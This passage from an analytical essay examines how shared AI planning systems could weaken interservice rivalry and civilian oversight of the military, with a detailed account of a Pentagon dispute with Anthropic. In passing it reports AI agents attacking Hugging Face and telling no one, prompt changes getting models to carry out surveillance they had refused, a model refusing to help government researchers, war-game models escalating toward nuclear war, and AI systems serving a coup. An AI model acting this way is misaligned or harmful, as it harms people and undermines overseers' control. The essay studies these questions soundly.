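When General Taylor refused to forward dissenting memoranda, General Greene at least knew of the refusal and could complain. If an administrator changed a setting so that certain warnings no longer appeared, nobody would know to complain unless someone was checking the settings.

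A force could let its AI systems send warnings to an inspector general, for example, or to a committee of Congress. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident said they had no one to notify, so a visible channel might have made a difference, though their lack of interest in finding one suggests that many would have ignored it. Such a channel would also carry false alarms. Software that reviewed every programme every day could have the same error rate as a rival service but produce more false accusations, because it would make far more accusations overall.

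Civilians who query the system themselves don't have to rely on anyone volunteering information. This would help a secretary of defense more than it would help Congress, because the secretary can order his department to give him access, while a committee would have to negotiate for it or write it into law. Senators could put follow-up questions to a model, perhaps more easily than to an admiral. But a model that misled them wouldn't face the penalties an admiral risks, which include the end of his career and possibly prosecution.

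### Separate services on a shared system

The premises about interests and access assume that AI systems have taken over the services' arguing as well as their planning, which has not happened. If the services keep separate budgets and chiefs, they can remain rivals while using the same software.

The Navy's staff could ask a shared model for every weakness in a new Air Force bomber, and the Air Force's staff could do the same for a new carrier. Like Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates, each staff would have a reason to keep asking after a neutral official would have stopped. A hostile question may bring out a flaw that the same model would miss in a balanced review. Officers would also still know things from their own ships and aircraft that nobody had entered in the system. These advantages will shrink if the services cut the staffs who know enough to ask hostile questions.

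Information missing from a shared network or model hurts every service that relies on it, and none of them may notice the gap. Rivalry is also a poor way to learn about the shared system's faults, because services that all depended on it would have as little reason to publicize them as they had with the F-35. The Air Force still runs its own battle network, so it has more reason to tell Congress about Maven's weaknesses than the Marines do, now that all Marine commands can use Maven.

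## New doctrine and dissent under one network or one model

A president who learns that a war plan is flawed still needs a better plan and officers willing to develop it. Rival services and mavericks have supplied both in the past. If one AI system planned for every service, it might offer civilians a narrower choice of doctrines. It might instead produce plenty of alternatives that nobody in the force had a reason to advocate, which would probably be harder to fix.

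### How alike are AI models' ideas?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 AI models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Software then scored how similar any two answers were in meaning. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

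In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison exaggerates the sameness. Two answers to the same request share a subject, so they typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas are quite different, and 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

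Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted answers by content. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river, but a few compared it to a glacier, a candle or a calligrapher. A military planner might likewise find unusual doctrines by asking a model many times. If 3 per cent of its answers contain an unorthodox option, an officer who asks 50 times has a 78 per cent chance of seeing one (1 − 0.97^50), but still has to recognise its value among dozens of conventional answers.

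Unlike those two studies, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, using 23 models and 390 prompts in 13 languages. About three volunteers answered each prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Replacing one shared model with several would therefore close only about half the gap in similarity between one model and a group of people.

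Writing a metaphor is a poor test of military planning. Almost anything can be a metaphor, but range, fuel and geography rule out most campaigns, so two planners may agree because they have both found the best plan. Two plans can also be worded similarly but differ on something important, such as which bank of a river to defend.

War games offer closer evidence of whether different models would disagree. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models from different companies play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Without a deadline, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude won only a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters. Yet no model ever chose to accommodate the enemy or withdraw, although the options included surrender. A president who took advice from all three would probably have heard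 real disagreement about how to fight but very little advice on how to back down.

Designers may also build current doctrine into a planning system. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, which drafts courses of action within seconds. Its designers supply the model with military doctrine and the details of the mission. A force trained in that doctrine can use the resulting plans, but this approach is poorly suited to finding new doctrine to replace it.

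### Can software supply the variety?

Defenders of a unified system can answer that software makes variety easy to produce. A model could draft the case for ten rival concepts in an afternoon, and a simulator could run each through thousands of campaigns.

Research on product design gives them some support. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ideas for new products with ideas from AI models. The AI ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth, but they resembled one another more. The researchers recovered almost all the lost variety by several methods, including giving the model different personas and pooling ideas from several companies' models. When they raised the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the ideas also covered nearly as wide a range as people's did, though some kinds of human idea remained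 hard for the models to reach. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that combining two prompting methods produced more varied ideas than people did.

A long list of options may contain few real alternatives. In *Not a Monolith* (2026), researchers had Chinese models write 25 strategies for each of three attitudes, including cooperative and aggressive. With the default prompt, the 25 strategies Qwen3-Max wrote for any one attitude all cooperated equally often, though other prompts produced more variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that answers from different companies' models still clustered around digital technology. If a defence ministry asked such models for new doctrine, it might get many variations on the same idea, such as a force with more software.

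An early attempt to have one model play a whole team of advisers produced little disagreement. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a war game about a crisis near Taiwan with 214 national security experts, then had OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game. The simulated discussions showed what the researchers called a "farcical harmony", and simulated teams of pacifists made much the same choices as simulated teams of "aggressive sociopaths". The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, and current models would probably play the roles better.

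Copies of a model also often give the same answer even when they are rewarded for differing. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and 16 AI models had to name something, such as a city or a letter of the alphabet, and were rewarded for giving a different answer from an unseen partner. Two people matched 3.5 per cent of the time, while two copies of a model matched 27 per cent of the time. Matches were less common between different models, and when models first listed many answers and then picked one at random.

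A service wins a mission by offering something the others can't. If three services each asked the same model to suggest a distinctive role, they might get the same suggestion. But each would be describing different forces, which should help make the suggestions differ.

Simulating thousands of campaigns is useful only if the concepts being tested differ. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) presents a formal model of firms that copy and test one another's practices. In the model, testing ten options instead of one helps a firm about 23 times as much when the available options are diverse as when they are alike. A simulator also contains its designers' assumptions. SAC's planners did not account for fire and radiation in 1960, so any nuclear wars they simulated would have left out both, no matter how many they ran.

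### Assigned advocates and interested rivals

A civilian who suspects too much agreement could order the system to argue against its own plan. Human groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate for this purpose. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research which found that people in this role often argue weakly for positions they don't hold. An AI model may suit the role better. The same paper cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate could improve a group's decisions under the right conditions.

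An assigned advocate's instructions limit how hard it argues, and organisations tend to like polite critics. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) prompts its model to challenge the consensus "gently but clearly" in no more than 75 words. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) prompts its model to start by agreeing with the others and to avoid repeating criticisms. These rules suit a discussion among colleagues. But the Navy was still attacking the Air Force's nuclear war plans in 1960, eleven years after the B-36 hearings, and a rule against repetition would have stopped its criticism early.

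A rival service also chooses which question to argue, which an assigned advocate cannot do. It has something to lose as well. The Navy gave up other weapons to pay for Polaris, which showed civilians that the admirals meant what they said. A model gives up nothing by making a case, and it will produce an equally fluent argument for the opposite case if asked.

A model has no budget of its own to protect, so it has less reason than a service to exaggerate, as the Air Force did about Soviet missiles. It should work well for a minister who already knows which plan to question, but it is a weaker substitute for a service that keeps raising an unwelcome question.

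### Polaris with a single planning system

If one planning system with access to everything the government knew had advised the Army, the Navy and the Air Force in 1956, it would probably have listed a submarine missile among the options. The Navy already had submarines that could surface and fire cruise missiles. The lighter warheads and better fuel that made Polaris practical came from different groups of researchers. The Navy combined the two advances after Edward Teller spoke to a study group, and a system that had read both groups' reports might have done so sooner.

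The system's ranking of Polaris would have depended on the measure it used. By the Navy's 1961 figures, a Polaris missile on station cost about a third more than a Minuteman. A system that ranked missiles by cost per ready missile would have chosen Minuteman, while one that ranked them by cost per missile surviving an attack would have chosen Polaris, unless it predicted that most of the silos would survive. The Air Force, which dominated strategic planning in 1956, had little reason to pick a measure that made its own bases look weak.

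The system might also have proposed the missile for the wrong job. Admiral Raborn, following the Navy's existing doctrine, first wanted to use it to clear a path for carrier aircraft. McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that language models are sensitive to how often things appear in their training data, so a model trained on the Navy's papers would probably have agreed with Raborn. The idea that changed nuclear strategy was to deter attack by threatening cities from the sea, but Navy officers had spent years objecting to the bombing of cities.

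If the Navy had kept its own budget, it would still have been the service that pressed the case for missile submarines. Its officers wanted a part in nuclear war, and a planning system would have helped them argue for one. The Air Force would have used the same system to find every weakness of the submarines, such as the difficulty of sending them orders. Civilians would have heard an argument much like the real one, perhaps with better figures on both sides.

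In a merged force under one commander, the submarine missile would have been one of many proposed weapons, and no service's budget would have depended on it. Its most likely sponsor would have been an outside group of scientists like the Killian panel, which did help make the case for a missile at sea. A merged force might even have paid for Polaris more sensibly, by cutting bombers rather than ships. But a commander who had spent his career in bombers could have given the missile low priority, and civilians might never have learned that it had been proposed.

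Rivalry mattered in this case mainly because it gave the Navy, a powerful organisation, a reason to promote the idea. An AI system could do much of the Navy's analysis without replacing that motive.

### Officers who disagree with the system

A maverick officer needs independent knowledge, a willingness to dissent, access to a powerful civilian, and protection. Officers would still learn things from ships, aircraft and exercises that the system did not record. Turning that experience into a new doctrine takes a lot of calculation. John Boyd reportedly used unauthorised Air Force computer time to work out his comparison of fighters. A planning system could help greatly with this work. A major with a good model could estimate the cost of a new force and simulate its battles, which once required a staff.

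An officer who builds his case on the official system also adopts its data and assumptions. If he has never done staff work without the system, he may not notice what it leaves out, because people learn to judge plans partly by making them and watching them fail. How quickly officers would lose this skill is hard to predict, but a force could slow the loss by having its staffs plan some exercises without the system.

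A reliable system can also make dissenters look foolish. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans it produces are bad, and an officer objects to 6 of those and to 18 of the 90 good ones. A quarter of his objections are right. If the system improves until only 5 plans are bad, and his judgment stays the same, he will object to 3 bad plans and 19 good ones. Only about one in seven of his objections will then be right. His superiors will have more reason to ignore him, although the remaining errors may be ones that no AI review would catch.

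AI could make it easier for a junior officer to be heard. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system in which a group member privately sends an objection to an AI model, which rewords it and presents it to everyone as its own. A minister could hear from hundreds of captains this way. But to overrule a service, a minister also needs a respected officer's public support, which anonymous messages can't provide.

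The same network could expose the officer. If it records what each user asks, an administrator can find out who has been estimating the cost of alternatives to the official plan, and the services would still control promotions. Congress could protect a few officers, as it did Rickover, but only those it had heard of.

### Could the AI system dissent?

AI agents have sometimes acted as whistleblowers in tests. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, a test of how often agents contact the authorities or the press after seeing evidence of great harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, told no one outside their group. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* also notes that Anthropic's models often refuse tasks that include surveillance, but in its experiments, simple changes to the prompt could get leading models to carry it out.

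A maverick who thinks a lawful and popular plan will lose the next war proposes a different doctrine, which is not much like reporting a crime. If a model refuses to work on the official plan, the plan stays in place, and the service can give the work to another model.

An AI system would have far more information than any maverick, but the armed forces would control most of that information. The system could reach a civilian only if someone had connected them. It would have little protection, because its developer could retrain it or its customer could replace it. Dowding's methods outlasted him because many people knew them, but an objection that existed only in a model could disappear with the next version.

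The system's willingness to dissent would depend on its training, and both the developer and the military customer have reasons to train dissent away. A model often sees only part of a situation, so some of its alarms will be false, and a false report about a secret operation could do great damage. The developer could also lose business, since the Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed that the military can switch suppliers.

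A model that obstructed a doctrine because it judged the doctrine mistaken would also weaken civilian control, which means that elected leaders decide. It seems safer for the model to take no action by itself but to give an authorised civilian the best case against current doctrine when asked. A service might still tune the model to be discreet with civilians, for the same reasons that SAC hid its war plan.

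### Would obedience be enough?

If AI systems always obeyed, civilians might no longer need mavericks to help them overcome resistance. Kennedy could not make the Army value guerrilla warfare, but an AI-run force would have fewer people to delay a change. A president could order a new doctrine and have revised plans for every unit within days.

This is a good argument about carrying out decisions, and it becomes stronger as a force depends less on people. But civilians must still know what to order. If the air force had obeyed Inskip perfectly but lacked Dowding's system of radar and control rooms, it would have had more fighters and little information about where to send them.

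Civilians could ask the AI system what to order, but they would be choosing from the options it listed. Models like Payne's, which never chose withdrawal in a crisis, might not list it. A president could still order a withdrawal plan and get one, but might not think to ask for one.

Obedience also removes a check on civilians who are wrong. When Churchill wanted more fighter squadrons for France in May 1940, Dowding objected that Britain could not spare them. An obedient system would have sent the squadrons without telling Churchill how few were left, unless he had asked.

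## Rival vendors, rival models and independent testers as substitutes

If one AI system served every branch of the armed forces, civilians could look for competition elsewhere. They could play AI companies off against one another, have different models check each other's advice, or rely on independent testers. They could also refuse the common system and give each service its own.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

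American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That autumn they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the talks failed. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

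Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, justified the company's limits to Emil Michael on the practical grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei wrote that the limits came from what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also held to the limits on principle, because it considered them essential to its purpose.

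Michael feared depending on a supplier that could refuse the Pentagon. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), he imagined the software failing or refusing a task during a war. At the time, the Pentagon had no alternative to Claude on its classified systems. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had also said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company for permission if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks that a vendor creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on.

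Both sides had a point. An elected government should decide how to use force within the law, but a model's maker is often the first to know what it can't do.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were very close to a deal.

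Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the law before her concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its own model. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought the law did require one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

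The two courts seem to have read the same incidents differently. According to Steptoe, the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on a claim that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about one operation, but that Amodei had then told the Pentagon the company did not object.

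On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a final victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude, since Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors.

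### Replacing a supplier

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could turn to rival vendors. Scientific American reports that within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026), Michael said in March that the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's model and that Google's Gemini would come next.

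The change was not easy. A senior official had conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). So the Pentagon probably needed months, not years, to replace its supplier.

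Michael said that relying on only one company would have been irresponsible and promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on any one model (Defense One, 2026).

The ability to replace a vendor gives civilians leverage over that vendor, but it does not tell them what the armed forces are hiding. Interservice rivalry did so in 1960, when the Navy told Eisenhower what was wrong with the Air Force's nuclear war plan. When OpenAI replaced Anthropic, the Pentagon got a working model on terms it preferred, but the change did not reveal any faults in the plans that officers had made with Claude.

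Vendors could seldom reveal such faults even if they wanted to. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government version of Claude gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. So although the company knew how Claude tends to fail, it could not have told a senator whether Claude had misjudged a target in Iran. OpenAI knew even less about how the military had used its rival's model. Palantir probably sees more, because it supplies the platform officers work on, but it would be reporting on its own product.

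Civilians learned something important from the dispute when Anthropic told them, without being asked, that its product was unfit for a use they wanted to keep open. Services rarely volunteer such information about their own weapons. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them.

The other companies' silence is hard to interpret. Their models might have been more reliable, or the companies might have had the same doubts but wanted the contract. According to Newsmax, OpenAI has said its own agreement contains assurances similar to those Anthropic wanted, so at least one rival seems to have shared some of the concern and handled it more quietly.

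The dispute may also discourage future warnings. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the ruling against other American vendors whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Like Admiral Denfeld's removal in 1949, this would raise *c*, the chance in the earlier calculation that someone who has found a flaw says nothing.

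The appeals court thought the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for pointing out a weakness. If so, a vendor can safely report that its model fails at a task as long as it lets the military decide whether to use the model anyway. But another court disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, so a cautious vendor may decide it is safer to say nothing.

Competition has also made the vendors' terms more alike. In February the Pentagon was talking to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI about reaching "the same baseline", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026). Axios reports an acknowledgement that the fight with Anthropic helped set the tone for talks with the other three. Common terms make it easier to switch vendors, but they also give a vendor one less occasion to explain why its model should not do something.

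### Vendors as interested parties

A vendor bargains with the Pentagon much as a military service does. The Marine commandant set conditions for sending his troops to Afghanistan, and Anthropic set conditions for supplying its model. Both could do so because civilians had no quick replacement for the troops or the model. While Claude was the only model on classified systems, Anthropic resembled one of Tullock's barons because its expertise and position made it hard to dismiss.

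Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply wanted power over military decisions. But Anthropic gave up less by offering this than it might seem, because it knew how difficult the move would be.

A company is harder to command than a service because it can turn down the government's business or sue over a contract, whereas generals can only argue, delay or resign. The lawsuit revealed private emails and the four-page memorandum in which Michael had justified the designation. Outsiders can also check later claims against the court record. On CNBC, Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader set of restrictions than the two described in Lin's order. He may have had other terms in mind, but without the court record few people could have noticed the difference.

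Vendors also advise the Pentagon on what to buy. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future military technology. Its co-leaders include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX supplies AI for classified networks, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which leads the Army's common data layer. Three watchdog groups sued, arguing that the study breaks the law on advisory committees. International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records but has not decided the case. MITRE, the non-profit company that runs the study, says that participants will gain no advantage in government contracts.

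Musk and Luckey know a great deal about new weapons, and their companies could gain from the advice they give. The admirals who proposed Polaris also knew their subject, and the Navy could gain from their proposal. But the Air Force knew what the Navy was proposing, so it could challenge the case for Polaris. Competitors can challenge much less of what a closed panel recommends, because they see less of it.

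### How different models behave in a crisis

A defence ministry could also buy several companies' models and ask each for advice. The studies of correlated errors found that accurate models from different companies tend to share errors, but Payne's simulated nuclear crises show that their strategies can still differ greatly.

His models chose from a list of actions ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. He gave each action a score, with all-out nuclear war at 1,000, but didn't show the models the scores. Claude's highest-scoring action in a game was typically around 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack, with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2's was typically 175, nuclear posturing, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Google's Gemini was the least predictable and the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

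A president with no deadline would therefore have received very different advice from Claude and GPT-5.2. With a deadline, when he would have had less time to question the advice, both models would probably have recommended threatening a strategic attack.

The models assessed one another well but did not always predict correctly. In one game, Gemini's assessment was that GPT-5.2 kept threatening stronger action than it took, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. A civilian who trusted GPT-5.2 because it had seemed cautious could make the same mistake.

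The study is a fairly weak guide to military advice. The models played rival leaders rather than advisers to a president, and newer models may behave differently. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of GPT-5.2's change. Still, the study is good evidence that buying a second company's model can add a different strategic judgement.

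Rival models still don't bring rival interests with them, so someone has to tell them to disagree.

### Debate before a less expert judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The judge may know much less than either debater. The researchers hoped that an honest debater could expose a lie more easily than a dishonest one could defend it. Their proposal is close to Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for advocates, with victory in the debate as the reward.

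Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues tested whether rival models can help a judge who knows less than they do in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a story that the judge could not see, then argued for different answers to a question about it. They could quote the story, and software checked the quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

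Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found narrower benefits in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), which used AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser whom the researchers had assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had read something the judges had not. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

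Debate helped most when the debaters had read far more than the judge, as planners have when they bring a minister a war plan. But the questions in these experiments had known answers, and the stories contained the evidence needed to find them. If one service wrote the only text, neither debater could quote a fact that the service had left out. Debate is therefore most useful to civilians judging a dispute when both sides have the relevant facts.

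### Independent testers

Independent testers can produce facts that neither a vendor nor a service has supplied. Congress created the Pentagon's main testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, as the military reformers had wanted. The Senate confirms the director, who reports both to the secretary of defense and to Congress. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. These reporting duties give the office better access to civilian leaders than most officers have.

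In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office, which had employed 94 people according to MIT Technology Review, to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have duplicated the services' own tests, but a second test by outsiders is not necessarily waste, because a service has a reason to pass its own weapon.

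Suppose the test office finds and reports 80 per cent of the flaws in any system it tests, but has the staff to test only half of all systems. Civilians then learn of 40 per cent of flaws. They would learn of the same share from a rival service that examines every system and also finds 80 per cent of the flaws, but reports only half of what it finds. With both sources working independently, they would learn of 64 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). These numbers are invented, but they show why a small test office works better alongside rivalry than as a replacement for it.

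AI models are in some ways easier to test than people. Lin found that a delivered Claude model does not change by itself, so test results remain valid until someone replaces it. Before the Pentagon approves a new version, its own evaluators and outside cloud companies test the model on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations.

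Better testing could have answered one of the Pentagon's complaints. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, but the appeals court accepted that the company could in theory influence the model through updates. An independent tester could check each update before anyone used it. Lin observed that the Pentagon had not explained why its tests would miss hidden biases.

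Such tests are not completely reliable. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose behavior evaluators can observe but not fully explain. Evaluators also cannot try every situation that might arise in a war, and a model can behave differently in those they haven't tested. They would learn more if they could inspect training records, the model's internal workings and logs from real operations, but both the vendor and the military would have to give them access.

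A test office also has a narrower job than a rival service. It can report that an AI system recommends the wrong targets, but it is unlikely to ask why the country needs so many targets, or to propose submarines in place of bombers. Its independence is also limited because the secretary whose programmes it criticises can cut its staff.

### A separate system for each service

The closest substitute for the old rivalry is to let each service keep its own data, staff and AI model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends spreading control of military AI so that no one person or small group holds it all. The aim is to prevent someone from seizing power. Coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems loyal to a coup's leader could do their work instead.

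This recommendation does not necessarily help civilians learn about flaws. A force could require several officials to approve any change to one shared system, which would make it harder for one of them to take control, but every service would still get the same analysis. Separate models under a single administrator might give civilians different advice while leaving the administrator dangerously powerful. To inform civilians and guard against a takeover, the services would need different systems controlled by different people.

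Separate systems make it harder for the services to fight together. If five services each run a different system and every pair needs its own connection, engineers must build and maintain ten (5 × 4 ÷ 2). A common standard reduces this to five, but the services then have to agree on what each record means. Delays matter more as operations speed up. An Army battery that waits for software to translate a Navy aircraft's report may lose its target, and a translation error could direct its fire at friendly troops.

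Giving each service its own AI system also makes it harder for civilians to find information themselves. A secretary of defense who could have asked a single system how many missiles remain might have to ask five, and each service could configure its system to hide embarrassing information. Strategic Air Command hid such information without AI. Civilians would therefore need the right to query every service's system directly.

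Much of the disadvantage of separation is avoidable because the services don't need to be separate in everything. They could share live combat data while keeping their own test and cost records, their own analysts, and models from different vendors for reviewing budgets and war plans. This would follow Enthoven and Rowen's distinction between wartime command and peacetime planning. The division would be hard to maintain, since Maven is already spreading from targeting into logistics and budgeting, and secure computing power for several models is expensive. Still, waiting a day for a second opinion is feasible in a budget review but not in air defence.

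Giving each service a different vendor could set the services' interests further against each other. A company that worked for the Navy would gain if the Air Force's system did badly, and its engineers would know what flaws to look for. It would also join the Navy in lobbying for more money, so civilians would probably hear more exaggeration as well as more criticism.

| Substitute | Separate knowledge | Independent judgement | Opposed interests | Route to civilians | Civilians able and willing to reward the better case |
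|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival vendors | Weak. They know their own models but see little of the military's use of them. | Partial. Their models share some errors. | Partial. They compete for contracts but all gain from more spending on AI. | Strong, though a warning may cost a vendor its business. | Mixed. Officials can switch vendors but may reward compliance over candour. |
| Rival models, including debate | None beyond the data they receive. | Partial. Strategies can differ sharply. | Only if someone assigns them opposite sides. | Only if civilians have access and ask. | Debate can help civilians judge, but cannot make them act. |
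| Independent testers | Strong for the systems they test. | Fairly strong. | Partial. They don't compete for missions, and the secretary can cut their staff. | Strong. The test director reports to the secretary and Congress. | Unchanged. |
| Separate systems for each service | Strong. | Fairly strong if the models and staffs differ. | Strong if civilians move money between services. | Strong while service chiefs can speak for themselves. | Unchanged. |
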